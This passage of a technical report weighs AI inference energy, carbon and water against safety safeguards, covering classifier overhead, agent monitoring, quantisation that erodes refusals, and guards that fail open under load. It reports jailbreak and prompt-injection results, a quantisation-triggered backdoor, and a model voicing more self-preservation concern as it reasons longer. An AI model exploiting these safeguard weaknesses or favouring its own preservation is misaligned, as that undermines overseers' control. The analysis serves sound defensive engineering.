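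Independent estimates of the energy used for ordinary chat roughly agree. Bahi adjusted published figures to a common boundary, and five estimates for the default version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large service, fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh per request. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues modelled a well-run service and got a median of 0.31 Wh. They also found that well-known estimates based on unrealistic conditions were 4 to 20 times too high. Only one of Bahi's five estimates is a measurement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate measurements would be.

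### Reasoning and agent sessions

A median text prompt is a poor guide to longer work. Bahi's central estimates rise steeply with the length of the job:

| Unit of work | Energy | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 | Seven estimates, one of them measured |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 | Ten estimates, all modelled |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 | One user's logs |
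| Coding-agent session | 321 Wh | 41–1,200 | Two users' logs |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 1,200–5,900 | Two users' logs |

A minority of long requests can account for most of a service's energy use. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that energy use can more than double if 10% of requests need long reasoning. This requires each long request to use more than 11 times as much energy as a short one (0.9 + 0.1 × 11 = 2). Judging by the table, the ratio is about 14.

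The 150 Wh figure comes from The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were cache reads, and 0.4% were visible output.

Hausfather knew his token counts exactly but had to guess the energy per token, because Anthropic doesn't publish that figure. He assumed that a cached token takes 10% as much energy as a new one, based on the ratio of Anthropic's prices at the time. Price is a shaky basis for this estimate because it can change without an equal change in energy use, and Anthropic cut its cache-read price by 75% a few weeks later. His range of 60 to 290 Wh covers ratios from 1% to 25%. He also describes himself as a heavier user than most.

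Luo and colleagues measured the energy directly by running an agent on their two-GPU server with an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. The agent repaired faults in real software, using 50 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and used about 830 Wh per task. That figure covers the whole server but not the building's cooling. It is more than five times Hausfather's estimate per prompt, largely because the server handled one request at a time.

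### Per token, per request or per completed task

The same experiment shows how much depends on the unit. Luo and colleagues also ran two sets of mathematics problems, with and without extended reasoning, and served ordinary chat requests in batches:

| Workload | Joules per output token | Wh per answer or task |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, server fully loaded | 0.92 | About 0.1 for 400 tokens |
| Easier mathematics, no extended reasoning | 29.7 | 12.3 |
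| Easier mathematics, extended reasoning | 29.8 | 14.9 |
| Competition mathematics, no extended reasoning | 29.8 | 49.5 |
| Competition mathematics, extended reasoning | 29.8 | 87.0 |
| Repairing software with an agent | 58.4 | 830 |

The four mathematics rows have almost the same energy per token, but the energy per problem varies sevenfold because some answers are much longer. A buyer who compared only energy per token would miss the extra energy that extended reasoning uses.

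Luo and colleagues emphasise that the agent used 63 times as much energy per token as fully loaded chat. Most of that gap comes from the lack of batching, since a mathematics problem run alone used 32 times as much as fully loaded chat. The agent's tools and growing context account for the rest, roughly doubling that figure. At the fully loaded rate, the hardest mathematics answers would need about 2.7 Wh instead of 87 Wh. A commercial service probably falls between the two, since long answers have to be run in smaller batches.

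Energy per request accounts for the length of the answer but not for retries and failures. *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that failed twice on a logic problem and succeeded on the third attempt. It used 487 joules over 21 model calls, or 23 joules per call. The successful attempt alone used 159 joules. Dividing all the energy by the number of correct results includes the failed attempts, as cost per successful task does.

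Measuring energy per successful task instead of per completed task changed which model came out best in 6 of 14 rankings, because some models used little energy per task but often answered wrongly. In a test of tool use, a small model called Granite 8B completed all 30 tasks but got none right, so its energy per successful task couldn't be calculated, even though its energy per completed task seemed acceptable.

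Panigrahy and colleagues also compared agents with a single call to the same model. The agent used more energy per correct result in 41 of 45 comparisons. The four exceptions all involved a calculation that the model usually got wrong by itself and the agent passed to a calculator. An agent that uses ten times as much energy per task can only use less energy per correct result if the single call fails more than 90% of the time. Adding more agents seldom saves energy either. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared set-ups on software tasks and found that the multi-agent one did not use the least energy in any of 15 combinations of task and hardware, although it was the best at finding vulnerabilities.

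Agents use energy to run tools as well as models, so *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) separates the energy of model calls from that of the whole task, which includes the tests an agent runs and the time the machine spends waiting. For the shop, an energy limit per correctly resolved conversation would be safer than a limit of 1 Wh per request, because an assistant could meet the per-request limit by splitting the same work into more calls.

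### Three ways to compare models and machines

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems by fixing part of the set-up. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), AI Energy Score and *MLPerf Power* (2024) each fix something different:

| | ML.ENERGY | AI Energy Score | MLPerf Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The model and the set of requests | The task, the GPU type and a batch size of one | The model, data and accuracy target, as in MLPerf's speed tests |
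| Allowed to vary | GPU type, batch size and how the model is split across GPUs | The model | The machine and its software |
| Hardware | NVIDIA A100 or H100 GPUs | NVIDIA H100 GPUs | The submitter's own, from tiny sensors to large servers |
| Energy counted | GPUs | GPUs | The whole system, with an external meter |
| Main use | Finding the best settings for a model | Ranking models | Ranking machines |

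ML.ENERGY users state how long a reply may take, and the software recommends the configuration that uses the least energy within that time. It chooses from the *Pareto frontier*, the set of configurations whose time or energy can't be reduced without increasing the other. AI Energy Score gives models a star rating based on a test with a batch size of one, which is easy to repeat but unlike the workload of a busy service. For the smallest devices, *MLPerf Power* describes a chip that signals when it starts and stops working, so that a separate meter can total the energy used in between.

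Elsworth and colleagues note that two ways of measuring energy use give results that differ about sixfold for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. One gives roughly 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour (1.7 Wh per prompt) and the other roughly 3,600 (0.28 Wh per prompt). Differences in batch size probably explain much of the gap.

All three methods require running the model on a metered machine. Outsiders can do that with open models but not with closed ones such as Claude or GPT. The developers could run the tests, but Bahi found no provider that had published measurements for its closed agent systems.

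The CLEER method, launched in September 2026, estimates the energy use of closed models from that of open ones. Sustainable AI Group measures open models on known hardware and matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it. VTC News' *Chatbot AI nào phát thải lớn nhất?* reports CLEER estimates for Claude Fable 5 of 2.8 Wh for a typical chat and 76.2 Wh for an agent session of one to two hours. The estimates for the small Claude Haiku 4.5 are 0.08 Wh and 5.29 Wh. A gap that wide is probably real, but small differences between closed models mean little, since two models can perform alike and run on very different hardware.

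CLEER also assigns every model the same number of tokens. Claude Sonnet writes nearly 60% more than Claude Opus, according to Nidhal Jegham, who built the tool, so the comparison favors models that write longer responses. Vals AI has started publishing its own estimates in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026) because model comparisons covered accuracy, speed and cost but not sustainability.

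### From energy to carbon

The carbon emissions of a request are its energy multiplied by the *carbon intensity* of the electricity, plus a share of the emissions from making the hardware. Carbon intensity varies by place and time. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) reports that a typical request to the open model Kimi K3, run on identical hardware, emits about 0.4 grams of CO₂ in Sweden, 1.6 in Ireland, 2.5 in Germany and 3.2 in Texas. Berget AI is a Swedish hosting company, so it has an interest in the comparison, but Sweden's electricity is much cleaner than Texas's. The company now shows customers an emissions figure for each request.

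Companies can also count the emissions from their electricity in two ways. *Location-based* accounting uses the carbon intensity of the local grid, and *market-based* accounting gives a company credit for the clean energy it buys. The grids Google uses averaged 345 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024, and its purchases reduced the market-based figure to 94. At the market-based figure, the median Gemini prompt emits 0.023 grams from electricity and 0.010 from other sources, mainly hardware, or about 0.03 in total. The location-based figure would raise the total to about 0.09.

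TechRadar reports that two researchers, Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, thought Google should have published the location-based figure and should not have compared its median with their averages. Their first point is strong if the aim is to know what the power stations near the data centre emitted. The market-based figure reflects what Google bought, and Google could have published both.

Mistral reported 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent for a 400-token response using location-based accounting, about 12 times Google's figure on the same basis. Mistral did not report an energy figure, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the model, dirtier electricity or a different way of counting hardware.

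Location-based figures normally use *average* intensity, the emissions of all power stations on a grid divided by their output. *Marginal* intensity is the emissions caused by one more kilowatt-hour. Suppose a grid gets 90% of its power from dams and reactors and 10% from gas plants that emit 450 grams per kilowatt-hour. Its average intensity is 45 grams per kilowatt-hour, but its marginal intensity is 450 if only the gas plants can raise their output.

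Averages suit dividing existing emissions among customers, and Berget AI uses them. Marginal figures are better for deciding whether to run a job now, later or somewhere else. They can also weaken the case for using a clean grid, if the extra electricity would otherwise have gone to a neighbour that burns gas. Estimates for a large new data centre should be based on which power stations get built to supply it. CLEER's default assumption of on-site gas generation, at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, suits some new American sites but would greatly overstate the emissions of a data centre on a clean grid.

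### Water

Data centres that cool by evaporation consume water, and Google calculates the amount per prompt as

water = (energy − overhead energy) × water usage effectiveness

Water usage effectiveness is the water consumed per kilowatt-hour of computing, which averages 1.15 litres at Google. At that rate, the median Gemini text prompt uses about 0.26 millilitres, or five drops. Mytton explains in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google metered the energy but used fleet averages for carbon and water. The water estimate therefore doesn't show whether a particular prompt used water from a wet or dry region.

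Ren mainly criticised Google for leaving out the water that power stations use while comparing its result with an estimate of his that included it. TechRadar cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study in which generating the electricity for US data centres took about 12 times as much water as cooling them. At that ratio, a Gemini prompt would consume about 3.4 millilitres in all, still far less than the 50 millilitres Google cited from Ren's work on the much older GPT-3.

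Google's total water consumption rose by 34% in 2025, to 10.9 billion gallons, so the industry still uses evaporative cooling. Altman called worries about water "totally fake" on the grounds that data centres no longer rely on it. Air cooling reduces water use on site, and Google plans to use it for new data centres where water is scarce. But it generally needs more electricity, and power stations may need water to produce that electricity.

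### Training and hardware

The carbon and water footprints of training are spread over all the requests a model serves, so the share per request depends on how many it eventually serves. Mistral reports 20,400 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water for training its Large 2 model, but it dates these figures "after 18 months of usage", so they may include some use as well. If all the carbon came from training, it would equal the emissions from about 18 billion responses at 1.14 grams each. Including training would then double the carbon per response for a model that served 18 billion responses, and multiply it by 11 for one that served 1.8 billion.

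Outsiders can't do this calculation for the leading commercial models. Watershed (2026), which sells software for tracking emissions, calls training the largest source of uncertainty in corporate AI emissions because no leading provider discloses a model's total lifetime use. For a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, its emissions estimates range from 3.2 to 13.4 tonnes, depending on how detailed the company's data are.

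According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research computing at each of three developers that Epoch AI examined. Experiments and abandoned models make up much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh when a share of all this computing is included, roughly twice the usual estimate for serving alone.

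Emissions from making the hardware are just as hard to allocate. Mistral had to approximate the emissions from manufacturing GPUs because no reliable inventory exists, although they make up a significant part of its total. A chip's manufacturing emissions are fixed, so each request's share is smaller if the chip stays busy for years. Training and manufacturing should count when a developer decides whether to train another model or order more chips, but not when someone decides whether to send one more request to an existing model, since that changes only the energy used to run it.

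## How safety measures and resource savings affect each other

Measurements show that safety and efficiency conflict in some cases but not in others. They can conflict because a safeguard is one more program to run, and because many ways of saving computation change the model that testers examined for safety. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic cut the computation needed for one kind of safeguard by more than 90% without making it easier to break. But a routine method of saving memory made one open model comply with about a seventh of the harmful requests it used to refuse, while its ordinary text stayed almost as good.

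*Safety overhead* is the extra computation or delay that safeguards add, as a share of what the main model uses. Published figures range from about 1% to 50%, partly because the safeguards differ and partly because the figures are percentages of different quantities.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic built as safeguards. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic made both by training the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku on examples that other models had written from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The classifiers blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts when they guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for Sonnet alone.

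In return, refusals on claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points and inference cost rose by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues estimated the cost increase from token counts and Anthropic's API prices, not from measured computer use. An average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 607 of output. Sonnet's prices at the time were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the exchange cost 6.7 cents. Having Haiku read the same text at $0.80 per million tokens added 1.6 cents, or about 24%. A price cut for Haiku would therefore have lowered the estimated overhead without changing the amount of computation.

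The refusal rate depends heavily on how many topics the classifiers cover. An early prototype that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 44% of claude.ai traffic. With better training, classifiers covering the same topics still refused about 1.74%.

### The two-stage design

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the request and the answer together. Testers found fewer ways past it, but it needed 50% more compute than the pair. Cunningham and colleagues then split the work into two stages.

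In the first stage, a *linear probe* scores every exchange by taking a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already calculates as it writes. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system decides by a weighted average of the two scores. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that such probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

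If the first check adds a share c₁ to the cost of all traffic and passes a fraction f of it to a second check that adds c₂, then

overhead = c₁ + f × c₂

Suppose the first check adds 1% to resource use and flags 2% of the traffic for a second check, which would add 24% if it ran on everything. Together, the two checks add 1% + 0.02 × 24%, or about 1.5%.

When f, the share of traffic escalated to the second stage, is small, the first stage accounts for most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues initially used a small language model for the first stage. It used a third as much compute per exchange as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic, so it accounted for 77% of the total. Replacing it with a probe cut the overhead about eightfold.

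A harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Developers can set the first stage's threshold low to reduce these misses, because a false alarm there only triggers a second check. Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system refused 0.05%.

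Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Overhead, with the old pair as 100 | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small model first | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

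If the old pair of classifiers added 23.7%, the final design would add about 0.8%, which fits the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But that figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, which cost five times as much per token as Sonnet 4.5, the model the system guarded in its trial. The same safeguard would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model.

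The evidence that the final design is the safest is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, but by the 4.7/n rule the true rate could be as high as 0.024 per thousand, which is above the rate for the old pair. The three newer designs together had eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair, so the improvement is probably real. It is still unclear which of the three newer designs is hardest to break.

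### Two refusal rates that don't match

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals by comparing the old figure of 0.38% with the new one of 0.05%, but they measure different things. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals over an unguarded model in 5,000 conversations, with classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. That rise amounts to about 19 conversations, so chance alone could move the figure by 0.17 percentage points either way. The 0.05% is the share of queries that the new system flagged in a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic. A rate per query also tends to be lower than a rate per conversation.

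Cunningham and colleagues also measured the old design on the new basis and found that it refused 0.073% of queries, which means refusals fell by about a third. The move to probes saved a great deal of computation, but the final design refuses slightly more queries than the two intermediate ones. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the paper's figure covers all refused queries, some of which were presumably harmful.

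### What OpenAI's 20% is a share of

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives a much higher figure. It estimates that the company's new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". That base is the computation used to run models in the monitored work, so it excludes unmonitored work and the rest of the computation that training requires. If monitored work made up 30% of all the inference OpenAI runs, monitoring would add about 6% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the actual share, that the 20% figure reflects internal research, and that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers.

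The monitoring covers all tool use by Astra, as well as training runs and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. Like Anthropic's system, it starts with detectors that need little compute and read the model's internal activity at every token. These detectors escalate suspicious activity to automated investigators, which check the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

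OpenAI doesn't break down the 20%, but the formula would give that figure if the first stage used almost no computation, each investigation used as much as the work it examined, and a fifth of the work was escalated. Closely reading a long agent session is a bigger job than deciding whether a chat is about nerve gas, so Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 20% can't be compared directly as measures of engineering efficiency. OpenAI also says its figure varies substantially between workloads.

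Efficient detectors also widened the coverage. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest, leaving some training and inference with tools unmonitored. A first stage that uses little compute per token makes it practical to monitor everything, so in this case efficiency helped safety.

### Added delay and added computation

OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. This kind of monitoring uses a great deal of computation but needn't slow the work down, because the model continues while investigators review the activity. A safeguard that must approve each action before it happens makes the user wait, even if it uses little computation.

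Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, ran three safeguards in parallel with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model. None of them added any delay, because each reached its decision before the model had finished its 200-token answer. They did take up hardware:

| Safeguard | Added delay | Extra GPU memory | Average attack success (11.0% with no safeguard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a separate safety model | None | About 140 GiB | 7.1% |
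| GradSafe, which uses the model's gradients | None | About 110 GiB | 10.8% |
| JBShield, which reads the model's internal state | None | About 5 GiB | 11.0% |

Llama Guard filled a second GPU. Min and colleagues could also run it on the same encrypted data as the main model. This needed no extra memory but cut the number of requests the system could handle at once from 16 to 8. The safeguard with the lowest overhead stopped none of the successful attacks.

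All of this ran on encrypted data, which the server processes without being able to read. Encryption makes inference much slower and much more memory-intensive, so the gigabyte figures don't apply to ordinary services, but the timing argument does. If the system holds the answer back until both are done, a parallel check adds delay only when it takes longer than the answer. A chat service, however, usually shows words as they arrive. If the first word is ready after 0.5 seconds and the check takes 0.6, the user waits an extra 0.1 seconds for the first word but no longer for the last.

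A service can avoid making users wait by showing text while a classifier checks it, but users may then see harmful text before the classifier stops the answer. Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut off the blocked ones where their classifier would have stopped them. In 117 cases, the part the user would already have seen was harmful.

If an agent can pay refunds or delete files, safety checks have to happen before it acts. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to inspect each tool call before an agent makes it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which documents and messages contain instructions meant to hijack the agent, each check took 0.6 seconds on average. With 4.2 checks per task, checking took 2.5 seconds, or 7.24% of task time.

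In exchange, the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On the benchmark AgentDyn, attack success fell less, from 21.2% to 9.3%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will do harmful jobs, completion of the harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

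Those lost tasks can add more to the time per completed task than the checks do. If the guard takes the same share of time on AgentDyn as on AgentDojo, each completed task takes about 18% more agent time than without a guard, and on AgentHarm about 45% more. A developer who reported only the 7% would badly understate the overhead per completed task.

Guards can also become cheaper without becoming worse. Some of the most accurate ones write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which makes them slow. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, started with a guard of this kind and gradually replaced its written steps with six internal ones that produce no text. They called the result CoLaGuard and compared it with GuardReasoner, which writes its reasoning, and Llama Guard 3, which doesn't reason. The score combines harmful items caught with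 false alarms avoided, and 100 is perfect:

| Guard (8 billion parameters) | Time per query | Tokens per query | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 4,408 ms | 289 | 83.77 |
| CoLaGuard | 342 ms | 13 | 83.78 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 111 ms | 4 | 75.55 |

CoLaGuard is 13 times as fast as GuardReasoner and equally accurate. Most of its eight-point lead over Llama Guard probably comes from better training rather than its internal steps, because it still scored 80.92 when Sai and colleagues switched those steps off. The drawback of the saving is that reviewers have no written reasoning to show them why CoLaGuard blocked something.

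### Saving memory on the key-value cache

*Quantisation* means storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and computation. An obvious candidate is the key-value cache, the model's working memory for a conversation. At 16 bits per number, the cache of the example model discussed under response time needed 66 gigabytes for a 200,000-token session. At 4 bits it would need 16.5 gigabytes, so the same machine could serve four times as many such sessions.

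Engineers usually judge these savings by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested whether refusals survive too. They took 11 open models with between 3.8 and 72 billion parameters, left the weights at 16 bits and quantised only the cache. Across five benchmarks they used 1,894 prompts, including 520 harmful requests from a set called AdvBench. A separate model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with those of human reviewers. The main metric is

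refusals lost = requests refused at 16 bits but answered at low precision / requests refused at 16 bits

At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, so an operator who watched perplexity would have seen nothing wrong. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3%, but it had broken down in general. Its perplexity was already about 1,800 times normal at 6 bits, and no one would have deployed it. Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8%, or about four refusals out of 484. At 3 bits, Llama's perplexity rose markedly, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals. General quality is therefore an unreliable guide to safety, whether that quality holds or declines.

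Xu and colleagues found no precision that was safe for every model. Gemma-2-9B remained safe at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of its refusals at 2 bits. Larger models seemed to stay safe at lower precision, since Mistral-Small-24B was still safe at 4 bits and its smaller relative was not, but safety collapsed at 2 bits even in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

Caches that use the same number of bits can affect refusals very differently. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit number format and 7.1% with another. In a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit values, it lost 0.2%. A supplier who describes the cache only as "8-bit" therefore leaves out information needed to judge its effect on refusals.

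Very low precision also damages the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and its rate of wrongful refusals rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. A developer who ran only one of these tests would miss either the unsafe compliance or the increase in wrongful refusals.

### Why refusals go first, and how to keep them

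Four bits can represent only 16 values, and a simple quantiser spaces these evenly over the full range of the numbers it stores. Suppose one position in the cached lists of numbers (a *channel*) varies from −40 to 40. The 16 values are then more than 5 apart, so a channel that varies only between −1 and 1 loses nearly all its information. Earlier research found that refusal depends on a few directions in a model's internal activity. If these directions run through channels that vary little, rounding can erase them while perplexity barely changes, because perplexity averages over everything the model does.

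Two repairs follow from this. Engineers can give each group of 64 channels its own range, so that one wide channel spoils only its neighbours. Or they can keep the cache of the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. Xu and colleagues devised a diagnostic that tests the layers one by one and recommends a repair. It takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model. Some of the results were:

| Model and precision | Refusals lost | After repair | Repair | Extra cache memory |
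|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | First two layers at 16 bits | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 7.3% | Groups of 64 | About 3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 bits | 10.2% | 4.2% | Groups of 64 | About 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 91.8% | 2.7% | Groups of 64 | About 3% |

How well a repair works depends on the model. Grouping the channels left Qwen at 88.2%, and protecting Gemma's first two layers helped very little. Mistral still lost 7.3% of its refusals after the best repair, which many developers would find unacceptable. For most models, though, using a few per cent more memory restored most of the lost safety and added less than 1% to the delay, which is much better than giving up quantisation.

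The study's metric counts refusals that turned into compliance but not the reverse, so the net rise in a model's failure rate could be smaller. The models tested were small and date from January 2025 or earlier, and commercial developers may well protect their caches better. Those developers seldom say what precision they use, so their customers can't check.

### Quantised weights and pruned models

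Quantising the weights is the older and more common practice, and the findings on it conflict. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that safety declined consistently across 66 quantised variants. They also cite a 2024 study by Egashira and colleagues, which showed that someone can build a model that behaves maliciously only after a user quantises it, so no test at full precision would reveal the problem.

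In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong and colleagues compressed three leading open models in five ways and scored them on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. Models with 4-bit weights were about as trustworthy as the originals, and moderate quantisation sometimes improved scores on ethics and fairness. Trustworthiness dropped significantly at 3 bits.

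These results can be reconciled. A score that combines many qualities can stay level while refusals decline, as perplexity did for Mistral. Quantisation methods also differ in which weights they protect, and models differ in which weights their refusals depend on. A finding of no harm at 4 bits is therefore reassuring about the models and methods tested, but weak evidence about any others.

*Pruning* removes weights that seem to contribute little. Hong and colleagues found that removing half the weights damaged trustworthiness significantly, and they concluded that quantisation was the safer way to save resources. But Hasan and colleagues, in *Pruning for Protection*, also from 2024, found that moderate pruning made three open chat models better at resisting jailbreaks, with no loss on standard benchmarks. The benefit was greater for models that were safer to begin with. The findings may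 differ because light and heavy pruning have opposite effects. The pruning method doesn't aim at safety, so any gain is accidental and can't be relied on without testing.

### Reasoning effort

Lowering the reasoning effort is another easy way to save money. If reasoning makes models safer, the saving has a hidden cost.

Some evidence suggests that models resist attacks better when they use more computation to reason. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. Many kinds of attack succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, in some cases almost never, even though OpenAI hadn't trained the models against those attacks. Longer reasoning didn't help against some other attacks.

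Reasoning can also help a model judge harm. Among the baselines that Sai and colleagues list, GPT-4o scored 74.2 at recognising harmful requests when it answered directly and 80.6 when it reasoned in writing first. For harmful replies, its score rose from 65.9 to 74.3. Models built for reasoning didn't always do better than GPT-4o. On the same two tests, o1-preview scored 76.3 and 69.5, below GPT-4o with written reasoning, and the open model QwQ-preview scored 65.9 and 54.6, below GPT-4o without it. The comparison within GPT-4o is more informative about the effect of reasoning, because the other models differ from GPT-4o in other ways too.

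*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., July 2025) reports a contrary result. Gema and colleagues constructed tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation when it reasoned for longer. Although these were statements in a test rather than harmful acts, they show that more reasoning can amplify a tendency that developers want to reduce.

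Extra reasoning probably helps when a model has trouble recognising a harmful request or remembering a rule. It probably helps less when the model's reasoning starts from a wrong premise, and it gives a capable agent more opportunity to work out a forbidden way to reach its goal. The models in these studies are all old now. A developer who offers several effort settings can't assume that safety rises or falls steadily with effort, and should test at least the lowest and highest settings.

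### Safety under heavy load

Testers usually run safety tests on machines with spare capacity. The same software may behave differently under heavy load, because engineers often give each component a time limit and a rule for what to do when time runs out.

Take a guard that needs 0.6 seconds of work per check on average and a system that waits at most 5 seconds for the verdict. In the simple queue described under response time, the share of checks that miss the limit grows quickly with utilisation:

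| Utilisation of the guard's server | Average time per check | Checks that miss the 5-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 s | 1.6% |
| 80% | 3 s | 19% |
| 90% | 6 s | 43% |

If the system *fails open*, it goes ahead without the verdict. A guard that catches 95% of harmful actions in the laboratory would then catch only about 54% at 90% utilisation. If the system *fails closed*, it blocks the action, which at the same utilisation would also stop 43% of harmless actions. The refund assistant should fail closed, since a customer can wait for a refund. For an assistant that relays emergency calls, a block could be the greater harm. The engineers have to choose in advance and record every skipped check, or they will find wrong refunds in the payment log that they did not expect from the tests.

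Two-stage safeguards can be overloaded when suspicious traffic surges. If an operator buys enough capacity for the second stage to read 2% of traffic, and a news event makes 10% of conversations look suspicious, the second stage has five times as much work as planned. Raising the first stage's threshold would reduce the load, but the system would then let through more harm just when more people are asking about the dangerous subject. Turning away some new sessions is safer, because the people already being served keep their full protection.

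A system short of memory may also drop part of the conversation, usually the oldest text, which in many products is the developer's instructions. If the shop's prompt limits refunds to €30 and the software discards it after a long exchange, the model can no longer refer to the limit. More refined methods discard whichever cached tokens seem least important. Xu and colleagues reviewed the main methods for shrinking the cache and found that their developers had measured perplexity or speed, but none had measured whether models still refuse the requests they refused before. Engineers can pin the instructions so that the software never removes them, and keep hard limits such as the €30 in the payment software, where a memory shortage can't affect them.

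Safeguards may also check only part of a long session, and one that reads only the most recent part can miss a harmful plan spread across the whole session. For one set of comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues cut their test conversations to 20,000 tokens, while agent sessions can reach ten times that length.

A faulty connection between components can have the same effect as overload. When Anthropic invited outsiders to break its first classifiers, one of them seemed to have found a method that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a programming error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier itself had worked correctly, so only a test of the complete system could have exposed the error.

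### Which changes call for new safety tests

A safety result belongs to a configuration, and cost-cutting changes configurations all the time. Retesting everything after each change would be wasteful, so it makes sense to match the test to what the change can affect:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Lower precision for weights or cache, or a new number format | Harmful and harmless requests, compared prompt by prompt with the old version |
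| Pruning, or a switch to a smaller model | The full set of safety tests |
| A different reasoning effort | Failure rates at the lowest and highest settings on offer |
| A new classifier, threshold or first stage | Harm caught and harmless requests blocked, with the whole system running |
| New rules for shortening the context | Long sessions in which an early instruction matters at the end |
| Less spare capacity, or new time limits | Harmful requests at peak load, with a count of skipped checks |
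| New hardware at the same precision and with the same software | A short check that the answers match |
| A lower price, or cleaner electricity | Nothing |

The short check for new hardware is reasonable because Xu and colleagues got the same results on different machines. It should cover the number format, since a new chip often comes with new software that selects a different one.

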